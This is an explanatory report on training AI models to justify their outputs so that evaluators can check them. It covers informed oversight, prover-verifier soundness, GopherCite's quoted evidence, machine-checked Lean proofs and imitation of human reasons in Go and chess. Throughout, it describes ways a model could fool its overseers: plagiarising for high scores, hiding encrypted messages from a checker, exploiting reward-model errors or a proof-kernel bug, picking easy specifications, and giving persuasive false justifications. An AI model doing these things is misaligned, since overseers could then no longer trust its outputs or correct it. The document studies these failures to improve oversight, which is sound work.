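# Training AI models to explain their outputs so that people can evaluate them

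## Why evaluators need explanations from the model

People who train or use an AI model often have to judge outputs that they cannot easily check on their own. One proposed remedy is to train the model to explain its outputs to the evaluator, meaning the person who judges them or, often in practice, another model standing in for that person. An explanation can be anything the model adds to help the evaluator, such as reasons, quotations, examples, or a warning about a weak step. It is useful if the evaluator judges the output more accurately with it than without it. An explanation can be pleasant to read, convincing, or even a true record of how the model reached its output without making the evaluator more accurate.

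*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that Jessica Taylor gave in 2016 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted in 2017, gives the example of a system trained to write stories that a person will score highly. This training produces good stories only if the person understands them well enough to score them correctly. Taylor doubted that this would hold for systems that optimize for the score much harder than those of 2016 did. A system far smarter than the person might manipulate them. Even a system that isn't smarter could get away with plagiarism, because copying takes only one source text, while detecting it can require searching every text that might have been copied. The story could also contain a hidden message. Taylor suggested that the time needed to embed such a message might grow only polynomially, while the time needed to detect it grows exponentially.

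Plagiarism by language models has since turned up in research writing. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that 50 machine-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. In 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method matched earlier work one-to-one or borrowed a significant part of it without credit, and the earlier work's authors agreed. Including cases where those authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%. Experts in a previous study, who had no reason to suspect copying, had rated proposals from much the same system as more novel than human ones. That system's own plagiarism check discarded about 1% of its proposals.

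The sample is small, and the measured rate of plagiarism may be inflated because the experts were told to presume plagiarism and the source authors had an interest in getting credit. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is higher, because thorough checking took so much work that the experts could not do more of it. Either way, novelty scores from unsuspecting experts would have been poor training data.

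Much of that labour is searching for sources. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which teams searched 100,000 articles for the sources of 200 fake papers, each made by a language model from two to four genuine papers. The best system put 85% of the true sources in its top ten and 96% in its top hundred, while a standard keyword ranking put 58% in its top ten. These results are respectable, but the organisers had selected fakes that kept recoverable traces of their sources, and they knew the sources were in the collection. Someone reading a new story can't assume either. With a correct list of sources from the model, the teams could have skipped the search and compared each fake with a few papers.

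### How an evaluator's scores train a model

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more probable. Here $x$ is the input (such as a request for a story), $y$ is the output (the story), and $r(x,y)$ is the reward.

People cannot score the enormous number of outputs that training consumes, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to imitate their judgements. Evaluators compare two outputs for the same input and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to assign numbers whose difference predicts the choice. In the standard form, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) sets out compactly, the probability that the evaluator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

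$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}.$$

If two outputs have equal rewards, evaluators are equally likely to prefer either one. If one output's reward is 2 higher, the chance that they prefer it is about 88%. The rewards also reflect whatever the evaluators missed. If they preferred copied stories because they were well written, the reward model will give copied stories higher rewards too.

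It also makes errors of its own, and a model trained to maximise the learned reward alone may exploit them, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Developers measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: sample outputs from the trained model, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was at the start. With $\pi$ for the trained model, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the price of drift, training maximises

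$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The penalty matters less than it used to. Nathan Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models that developers now tend to use a small fixed $\beta$, and that many recipes for reasoning models and agents drop the penalty altogether. Lambert's reason is that rewards from a program that verifies the answer are much harder to exploit than rewards from a reward model, but no such program exists for stories.

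The KL penalty also cannot correct a mistaken score. The model that maximises the objective above gives each output its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the evaluator scores an original story and a plagiarised one equally, their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model, so the training does not discourage plagiarism. If the plagiarised story scores 0.1 higher and $\beta$ is 0.05 (the setting in one open-source training library that Lambert cites), its odds against the original rise about sevenfold. A larger $\beta$ would reduce that factor, but it would equally reduce the effect of correct scores.

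### The proposal and where it came from

The alternative is to improve the score itself. For input $x$, the model gives an output $y$ and an explanation $e$. The evaluator uses $e$ to help score $y$, so the reward becomes $r(x,y,e)$, but the score is still supposed to measure how good $y$ is. For the story, $e$ could list the works that the story copies from or alludes to.

The idea goes back to a 2016 post by Paul Christiano on what he named the "informed oversight" problem. Christiano had been arguing for systems that take whatever actions a human overseer would rate highly, and such systems can be no better than the ratings. MIRI's research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), lists the problem third among eight topics and asks how to train a reinforcement learner to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its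 performance accurately. MIRI committed about half of its research time to the eight topics when it announced the agenda (*New paper*, 2016).

Taylor and colleagues distinguished informed oversight from scalable oversight, in which developers have to work with little human feedback because it is expensive. They were concerned with systems so complex, and potentially so deceptive, that the feedback would be wrong even if it were free.

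They offered no method, ran no experiment, and acknowledged that much was missing. A list of sources helps expose plagiarism but not hidden messages, and it is unclear what kind of explanation would be open-ended enough to also expose an offence that nobody has thought of. They also wanted the explanation to be as informative as possible even when it lowers the output's score, but rewarding the system for the score alone favours a less informative explanation in those cases.

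Taylor's talk prompted the worry that the explanation $e$ could be abused in the same ways as the story $y$. It can be, unless $e$ is easier to check than $y$, and a list of sources is only partly easier. The evaluator can open each listed work and see whether the story resembles it, but to find out whether a work is missing from the list, they have to search the library again. The scheme needs evaluators to accept correct outputs that come with honest explanations (completeness) and to reject incorrect outputs whatever the explanation (soundness).

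### Why a cleverer evaluator is not enough

Christiano argues, and Taylor and colleagues repeat, that choosing an evaluator smarter than the model may not be enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Their version of the story-writer is well below human intelligence, and it copies a novel using a simple rewriting scheme that defeats a text search. A person comparing the two novels would spot the copying at once, but more intelligence would not help someone who has only one of them.

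Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website of technical explainers, states the condition more exactly. Let $U(y)$ be the real value of the output $y$. Rewarding the model with the evaluator's score rewards it for $U$ only if the score is an efficient estimate of $U$ relative to the model. Roughly, this means that nothing the model has computed predicts which way the evaluator will err. Otherwise, training can raise the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors. An evaluator with greater general ability than the model can still fail to meet this condition, because the model "may think thoughts B does not" (B is the evaluator) while producing its output.

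Consider a sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and is too large for an evaluator to finish by trial, unlike a newspaper grid. A model finds one solution but outputs only some of its squares, and the evaluator has to decide whether those squares belong to any complete solution. Even if the evaluator is much better at sudoku than the model, most of the solutions they find will disagree with the model's squares, which doesn't show whether those squares belong to a different solution. If the model gives the remaining squares as its explanation, the evaluator can check the complete solution mechanically.

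One-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, give a clearer example. Suppose an output is good if such a function produces it from an input beginning with 111. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether it is good, but anyone who is also given the input can check by computing the function once.

In these cases the model already has the missing information and loses nothing by disclosing it. Hidden messages are different. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that makes pictures of cats, whose least significant bits should be random, and a second system that checks those bits for messages to an outsider. If both systems know the outsider's public encryption key and neither knows the private one, the checker cannot tell an encrypted message from random bits, however clever it is, so it has to give all the pictures the same score. A comment on the Arbital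 page points out that, unlike in the earlier cases, there can be a short proof that a picture is bad but no short proof that it is good. An explanation could help only by revealing the message. Requiring the system to generate its random bits in a provably random way would solve this case, but would not carry over to very different ones.

The evaluator could instead refuse to reward anything they cannot verify, but then good work they cannot follow would get no credit. Or the evaluator could inspect the model's internal computation to learn what the model knows. That would meet the condition directly, but it requires understanding how that particular model works inside. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues judged transparency research to be a good first step that did not yet deal with highly capable systems able to manipulate their supervisors. An explanation in words or examples requires less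 of the evaluator, but it also gives less assurance because the model chooses what goes into it.

### Training, auditing and use

An explanation can improve the rewards during training, help an auditor examine a finished model, or help a user decide whether to act on a single output. The same explanation may work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

During training, the evaluator's scores change how the model writes later outputs and explanations. Occasional scoring mistakes do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But if some feature of a story or its explanation reliably leads evaluators to score it too highly, training will make the model produce more of that feature. Accurate scores can also improve later outputs. If evaluators use a list of sources to identify copied stories and mark them down, training stops favouring copying, and later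 stories may not need such a list.

An auditor wants to know where a model fails and how often. Gupta and Pruthi's experts did this by hand, on documents from systems that other researchers had already presented as capable of original work. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how specialised AI agents could automate the work by looking for situations that trigger failures and measuring how close a deployed system is to them. Auditors can spend hours on one output, and they can first test the explanations on cases where they know the correct answer. Audits don't teach the model to write explanations that please auditors unless the verdicts are used in training, though a model that learned to please evaluators in earlier training will still have that habit.

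Users have the hardest task because they see one output, have perhaps a minute to judge it, and usually have no known answer to compare it with. They can accept the model's verdict when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance), and extra text can make either error more likely. For example, when a model checks a story for plagiarism, a list of forty borrowings with page numbers would suit an auditor, but an editor deciding this afternoon whether to print the story needs to know about the one novel it was copied from. The editor may stop reading the list before reaching that novel.

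## What makes a justification checkable

A justification is an explanation that a model gives as a reason to accept its output. It is checkable if it lets the evaluator accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) split checkability into two conditions, completeness and soundness, which they took from the theory of interactive proofs. In that theory, a verifier with limited computing power must decide whether to believe a powerful prover that may be lying.

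Suppose that an honest model $\pi$ receives an input $x$ and gives an output $y$ with a justification $e$. Let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $V(x,y,e)$ be 1 if the evaluator accepts it and 0 if they reject it. Completeness means that the evaluator accepts correct outputs with honest justifications:

$$\text{for every } x, \text{ with } (y,e)=\pi(x):\quad c(x,y)=1 \implies V(x,y,e)=1.$$

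Soundness means that no justification gets an incorrect output past the evaluator:

$$\text{for every } \pi'\in\mathcal{H} \text{ and every } x, \text{ with } (y',e')=\pi'(x):\quad c(x,y')=0 \implies V(x,y',e')=0.$$

Neither condition is enough alone, because an evaluator can satisfy completeness by accepting everything and soundness by rejecting everything. Kirchner and colleagues' version of completeness also requires the honest model to get every answer right. Completeness concerns one honest model, but soundness covers every model in the class $\mathcal{H}$, including any trained to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues let $\mathcal{H}$ be the honest model's own family, so an evaluator whom no model in that family can deceive might still be deceived by a more capable model.

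People and neural networks never meet these conditions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues ask that the evaluator accept most of the honest model's correct outputs and have a low false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the evaluator accepts. They measure that rate on outputs from a second model that tries to fool the evaluator, because ordinary mistakes are too easy a test. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 95% of its correct outputs and 10% of its wrong ones. About one in forty accepted outputs is then wrong. If training makes the wrong outputs more convincing and the false positive rate rises to 60%, about one in seven is wrong, even though the model is still right 80% of the time.

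### Checkable, faithful and persuasive

A faithful explanation correctly reports what caused the model's output. Kirchner and colleagues point out that an output can be easy to verify without any account of how the model reached it, and hard to verify even with one.

A model that fills in part of a very large sudoku could justify its answer by providing the complete grid. An evaluator can check the grid, but it doesn't show how the model found the squares, and ten thousand digits won't persuade anyone who doesn't check them. The model could instead say that it copied the squares from a puzzle forum. That explanation is faithful if the model did copy them, but the forum may have been wrong. The model could also use an expert's vocabulary to describe a long chain of eliminations that it never carried out. A hurried evaluator may find this more convincing than the other two explanations, although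 it is false and impractical to check.

An evaluator judging this one output should want the grid. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next puzzle would learn more from the forum. Researchers test for that kind of truthfulness separately, for instance by checking whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do on other inputs.

### Short proofs and short disproofs

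The sudoku, one-way-function and cat-picture cases from Arbital are good tests of the definition because there is no doubt about which outputs are good.

The justification for a partial sudoku solution $y$ is a complete grid $w$ that obeys the rules and agrees with $y$. For a grid 100 squares wide, a computer looks for repeated numbers in 100 rows, 100 columns and 100 boxes, then compares the grid with the printed clues and with $y$. This takes tens of thousands of steps, while the number of ways to fill in the empty squares is astronomical. Completeness holds because a model that solved the puzzle already has $w$. Soundness holds because no valid grid exists if $y$ belongs to no solution, so $\mathcal{H}$ can include every possible model.

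The one-way function $O$ works the same way. A string $y$ is good if $y=O(111w)$ for some $w$, where $111w$ is $w$ with 111 in front, and $w$ is the justification. But completeness depends on how the model got $y$. If it copied $y$ from a trusted list of good strings, the output is good but the model has no $w$ to show.

A model can't point to any single thing that proves a cat picture hides no message, because the claim covers every message that might be there. Arbital gives a simpler example of the same difficulty, in which a string $y$ is good if it is *not* equal to $O(111w)$ for any short $w$. The model is supposed to choose $y$ at random. If it cheats by using $O(111w)$ for some short $w$, then $w$ is a short disproof of the claim that $y$ is good, and anyone can check it. If the model does as asked, it has no comparable proof that $y$ is good, because $y$ doesn't show how the model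 chose it. An evaluator who wanted to rule out every $w$ of up to 100 bits would have to try about $2.5\times10^{30}$ strings, which would take 80 billion years at a trillion per second.

For the picture, the short disproof is the hidden message together with the random number used to encrypt it. Anyone can encrypt the message again with the outsider's public key and check whether the result matches the picture's bits. It has to be the outsider's own key, because a key invented afterwards can "decrypt" any string of bits into any message of the same length. But only the model that hid the message has the message and the random number, and a reward for acceptance favours leaving them out. The evaluator therefore receives no disproof whether the model is honest or dishonest.

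A comment on the Arbital page adds that in realistic settings there will be many arguments on both sides. The same is true of factual questions. The model can cite evidence for its answer, but the evaluator also needs to know what evidence the model left out.

### Verified quotes

DeepMind's GopherCite answers a question and attaches a word-for-word quote from a web page. To build it, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, started with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed Gopher a few examples of the format, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotes, and paid contractors to pick out the good ones. They then trained the model briefly on the resulting set of about 5,000 examples, after which about 75% of its quotes were exact. To make the rest exact, they restricted the model while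 it was quoting so that it could only produce text that occurs in the source.

Raters then saw a question and two answers, each with its quote, and marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and whether the quote supported it. An answer counted as supported only if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer that the rater knew to be false did not count. The rater also chose the better of the two answers, and a reward model learned to predict these choices from 33,242 rated pairs. The model's input included the quote but not the rest of the page, so that its predictions were based on the same material the raters had.

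Menick and colleagues used the reward model to train GopherCite by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, and to select the highest-reward answer from up to 64 that GopherCite wrote for each question. Selection contributed more than reinforcement learning. On 115 short factual questions, raters found the first answer from the briefly trained model, before reinforcement learning, plausible and supported 50% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 61%, while selecting from 64 of the briefly trained model's answers raised it to 80%. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5%. On 121 questions that called for a longer explanation, the best system combined both methods and scored 67%. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions where its reward was lowest, its scores on the rest rose above 90% for the short factual questions and above 80% for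 those needing a longer explanation.

The raters do seem to have read the quotes. When Menick and colleagues paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters accepted only 3.5% of them. Still, the 80% figure is the share of answers that raters accepted, and it doesn't measure how many of those answers were wrong or whether the quotes made the raters more accurate.

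A further test, on TruthfulQA, gives a better idea of soundness. Its questions are likely to elicit false answers, often because they involve a popular misconception or a figure of speech. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When Menick and colleagues had the same answers rated without their quotes but next to the dataset's reference answers, only 22.4% were rated true. At least 37% of the answers were therefore false but had a quote that raters accepted, so the false positive rate (the share of false answers that raters accepted) was at least 47%. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan.

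These raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true, but the instructions had not prepared them for slogans and fiction. Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in the format. If no web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, a model has nothing to quote for the true answer, but it can support the false one with a quote that a rater can just about accept. GopherCite did answer correctly that people use all of their brain, because someone had written an article debunking the 10% myth.

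A real quote can support a false claim because the software guarantees only that the words occur in the source. The rater judges whether the words support the answer, and in GopherCite's case nobody checked whether the source was right, since the system passed on whatever Google Search returned. The model also chooses the quote. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. A quote is enough to show that the study found an effect, but a quote alone can't establish that the research as a whole supports the effect, because that also depends on every study the model left out.

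Completeness also fails, because an evaluator who insists on a quote will reject claims that no short quotation can establish, even when they are true. Two such claims are that no US president was ever an AI researcher and that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam".

Newer AI research assistants search the web repeatedly and write whole reports with citations. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) cites a growing body of work finding that AI citations are often unsupported. In a characteristic failure, the citation leads to a real page that does not support the claim (*On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, 2026, drawing on work by Onweller and colleagues). Such a citation can look like a checkable justification to anyone who doesn't open the page.

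How often citations appear to fail depends a good deal on who or what checks them. Researchers mostly leave the checking to software, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* reports that automated checkers are inconsistent and disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. Suppose 80% of a system's citations support their claims. A checker that passes 90% of the good citations and 20% of the bad ones will report a support rate of 76%, while one that passes 98% of the good and 50% of the bad will report 88%. The paper's remedy is to anchor such evaluations in human labels. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* is more optimistic, reporting that small checking models match large ones at a fraction of the cost, but a small model that matches a large one may also share its mistakes.

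### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics and software, a program can do nearly all of the evaluator's checking. Someone writes the claim as a formal statement in a language such as Lean, and the model writes a proof as code. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up.

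Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work this can save. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number above 2. In August 2026, agents built on Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of 13 million lines in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents also wrote the intermediate statements, but a person who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore those, because the kernel checks that the whole chain ends in the line that people wrote.

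Like the claim about the cat picture, the theorem rules out infinitely many cases, but it has a proof. Such a claim can be proved when its subject has enough structure for one proof to cover all the cases. Good encryption leaves no such structure in the picture's bits.

People can check a proof this way without understanding it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich answered "Not yet" when asked whether he understood the proof. For deciding whether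 to accept the theorem, the code is a better justification than a traditional paper, which Kontorovich said takes work to verify but leaves the reader with a deep understanding of why the result is true.

The kernel can contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and users can also check a proof with more than one version of the kernel, since several exist in different programming languages. This precaution matters most in training, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs would also be rewarded for exploiting such a bug.

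Many results don't come with code. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *The Day Proofs Became Cheap*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, says that about 42% of the principal results have formal proofs that a computer can check. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some results without such proofs could contain issues. The only justification for the results without formal proofs is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, which experts have to read line by line.

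Even with code, a person must read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the intended claim. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, so the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

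Experts can disagree about whether a formally proved statement is the right one. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. After the Lean code came out, Woit, a harsh critic of the announcement, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it establishes existence only in a weak sense. Under the official description of the problem, existence in that sense counts only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory, which Woit says OpenAI had not done. A proof checker cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what the theorem amounts to and not about the logic of the proof.

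The same gap can exist between the code and an accompanying paper. When OpenAI released its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, it described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, compares the two and finds that in one lemma the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But "it has been checked in Lean" is not a good reason to accept the paper's argument, because Lean checked the argument in the code, which differs from the one in the paper.

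The right statement is harder to write for software, because it has to describe how a messy program should behave. Also in October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported on proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries. The Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine describes some of the work in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it fails, and turned them into formal specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not fail under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps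 explain why years of ordinary testing had missed it.

Claude wrote the specifications as well as the proofs. If a developer rewarded a model for every proof that passes, the reward would favour specifications that are easy to prove. Starting from existing tests limits the model's choice of specifications, but someone still has to read them to see what they cover. Anthropic stresses that each guarantee applies only to the properties, inputs and assumptions written into it. All the proofs concern single-threaded programs for one type of processor, running in a simplified model of Linux.

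Such assumptions can fail in practice. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes fuzz testing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the program needs to run but that the proof did not cover.

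## Learning justifications by imitating people

Most outputs can't be checked with a formal proof or a quotation. But people who do a task well can often explain their choices, and a model might learn to do the same by imitating them. Christiano proposes this in Arbital's *Imitation and justification*. His example is Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them.

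A model can learn Go from people by learning to predict their moves and then playing the kind of move it predicts. Christiano adds justifications to this procedure:

1. Each time a person makes a move, they justify it, for example by pointing out which groups are dead (unable to avoid capture).
2. The model learns to reproduce the moves together with the justifications. People may have to adjust their justifications to make them learnable.
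3. When the model plays, it produces a move with a justification and then throws the justification away.

Training could continue while the model is in use. Occasionally, the model would output a move and a justification without acting on them, and a person would supply their own. A second system, the distinguisher, would try to tell which came from the person, and the model would learn to make the two as hard to tell apart as possible. Because the model is trained to match people's justifications rather than to produce ones that seem good, it gains nothing by manipulating an evaluator, unless people's own justifications are manipulative.

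### The claimed benefits

Christiano expects justifications to speed up learning, because moves alone leave out much of what a player is thinking about. In Go, a ladder is a chase across the board in which one player threatens to capture the other's fleeing stones with each move. A ladder breaker is a stone further along the path that lets the fleeing stones escape. Good players see the ladder breaker in advance and don't start the chase, so a model could train on many games without learning why that stone matters. A player who mentions the ladder breaker when justifying a move teaches the model this directly.

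Justifications could also make a model easier to correct. If a Go model plays badly because it mistakes a live group for a dead one, its justification may contain that mistake. This only helps if someone reads the justification before the model discards it.

Justifications also help the distinguisher. Without them, it can't safely mark down a machine's moves for looking pointless, because some human moves will look pointless too. Once it has seen people's reasons, it can give a low score to a complicated move that serves no goal a person would claim to have.

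A variant uses two models, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes an action and justifies it, Bob criticises the justification, and the two argue. Nobody declares a winner, unlike in a debate with a judge. Each model tries to behave as a person would in its role, and sometimes a person takes one of the roles. The distinguisher reads the whole argument before guessing which players were human. If people in Alice's role usually win, losing would help the distinguisher identify the model, so the model learns to argue well without being explicitly rewarded for winning. In normal operation, the process stops as soon as Alice proposes an action, without involving Bob.

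### Do reasons speed up learning?

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, tested a method similar to the proposal in a simulated grid of rooms, where an agent carried out missions such as opening a door or putting one object next to another. The agent trained on a million demonstrations that paired actions with thoughts such as "open red door to explore". It learned much faster than an agent that imitated only the actions, and also beat a control of the same size trained without the thoughts. Its advantage was larger on missions less like those in training.

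The thoughts also helped Hu and Clune correct the agent's training. An early version kept switching between the same wrong plans, and they realised from its thoughts that it had trained only on perfect plans and had never practised recovering from a bad one.

But these thoughts came from a hand-coded program that solved the missions, not from people. Hu and Clune translated the program's internal plans into English, so apart from some noise they added, each thought was the real reason for the action that followed. The reasons people give are less reliable, and Hu and Clune warn that an imitator could inherit people's false but persuasive rationalisations. Their agent also needed its thoughts to act, because it chose each action based on them.

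*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) studies something closer to a justification that the model can discard. Learning to predict explanations helped the paper's reinforcement learning agents master relational and causal tasks that were hard to learn from reward alone.

There is similar evidence from Go itself. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LoGos to write out an analysis of likely moves and their continuations before choosing one, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. LoGos chose an acceptable move in about 88% of 1,000 test positions, while a version that first learned to predict the move without the analysis stayed below 50%. The analyses it learned from came from KataGo, a strong Go program, so this result supports learning from reasons but doesn't show that people's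 reasons would work as well.

The reasons that teach a model best may also be hard for people to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning for the same questions. The long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek's R1 model gave the best results for three of the four, but people rated them the least interpretable. The reasoning people rated most interpretable, which an algorithm had built from the relevant facts, improved the models least. This matters if an evaluator has to use the model's justifications, but not if the model discards them.

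### What people can demonstrate

Christiano's main worry is that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* he suggests that the person could do the task in a way that is easy to imitate. The person must still succeed at the task but tries to be mistaken for the model, while the model is trained to be mistaken for the person. This can teach the model only what both of them can do in the same way. If the person can move only by walking and the model only by crawling, the model won't learn to move at all. Going further would take an additional bootstrapping process, and Christiano was less sure that this would work.

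Imitation alone can't produce justifications for work beyond people's abilities. For example, no one could have shown a model how to write the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Even experts seldom record their reasons. Ma and colleagues collected more than five million Go games but only about 100,000 comments on positions. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) points out the same shortage in chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen built their model, QUEEN, without human justifications. They connected a language model to the network of a strong chess engine and gave it sample explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol. The model then analysed the positions its best candidate moves led to, combined the results into an explanation of the current position, and trained on that explanation.

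Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. Its explanations include the moves it predicts will follow, which a reader can check with a chess engine. The test of the explanations themselves was weaker because language models, rather than people, judged their coherence.

### Copying the form of a reason

A model can also learn to sound like a commentator without learning when the comments are true. Strong amateur players examined 226 of LoGos's answers and found that 218 of the moves were right. Only 121 of those 218 moves came with a correct explanation. The explanation was incorrect for 37 and ambiguous for 60, such as a remark about "establishing strong positional influence" that would fit almost any opening. The reinforcement learning had rewarded good moves and accurate estimates of the chance of winning, but not correct explanations.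 An evaluator who rejected every move with an incorrect explanation would have rejected 37 right moves and only 3 wrong ones.

In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) trained LoGos further on human commentary and on labels for Go terms, then tested it on a single term, atari. A move is atari if it leaves an enemy group with exactly one adjacent empty point, so that the player could capture the group on their next turn. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in where one stone was, which made a given move atari in the first position but not in the second. The model got both right in only 14.6% of pairs. It called the move atari in 73% of the positions where it was and in 60% of those where it wasn't.

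The model often chose badly when it gave the false label. Where the move wasn't atari, it was far worse than an alternative. In the few cases where the model's estimates clearly favoured one of the two moves, it preferred the bad one 91% of the time if it had called it atari, and 50% of the time if it hadn't. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the label caused the preference. If it did, the false justification would be useful in the way Christiano hoped, because anyone who knows the rules could find the mistake by counting the empty points. Someone who doesn't know the rules would see a fluent justification without noticing the mistake.

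### Do rationales help lay people?

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much people gain from rationales, the free-text explanations that a model writes with its answers. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read the rationale, and answered again, and the majority answer counted. The researchers classed a rationale as useful if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards, not useful if they were wrong afterwards, and unsure if they were right both times.

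Most of the analysis used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. The three models were GPT-3, which was given six examples, and two smaller models from the T5 family. The training of the smallest, T5-Large, comes closest to Christiano's proposal because it used the full training set of questions, answers and human-written reasoning.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
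|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60% | 20% | 26% | 54% |
| T5-3B | 57% | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| T5-Large | 67% | 15% | 44% | 41% |

The paper's main finding, that only 20% of rationales are useful, is the best model's result. The measure is also strict, because a rationale can't count as useful if people already knew the answer. With GPT-3's rationales, people corrected at least 44% of the answers they first got wrong. But "not useful" covers both right answers that people changed to wrong ones after reading the rationale and answers that were wrong all along, so these figures can't show whether people became more accurate overall.

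They do show how accurate people were after reading the rationales, which is the sum of "useful" and "unsure". People were right 74% of the time with GPT-3's rationales, above the model's own accuracy of 60%. With T5-Large's rationales, they were right 56% of the time, less often than if they had accepted the model's answers without reading anything.

Usefulness was barely related to whether the model's answer was correct (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). A model can answer correctly and still leave out a step that the reader needs. When asked whether Apollo and Baldur share similar interests, one model wrote that Apollo is the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur is the god of light and peace. The right answer is yes, but people who read this explanation still got it wrong.

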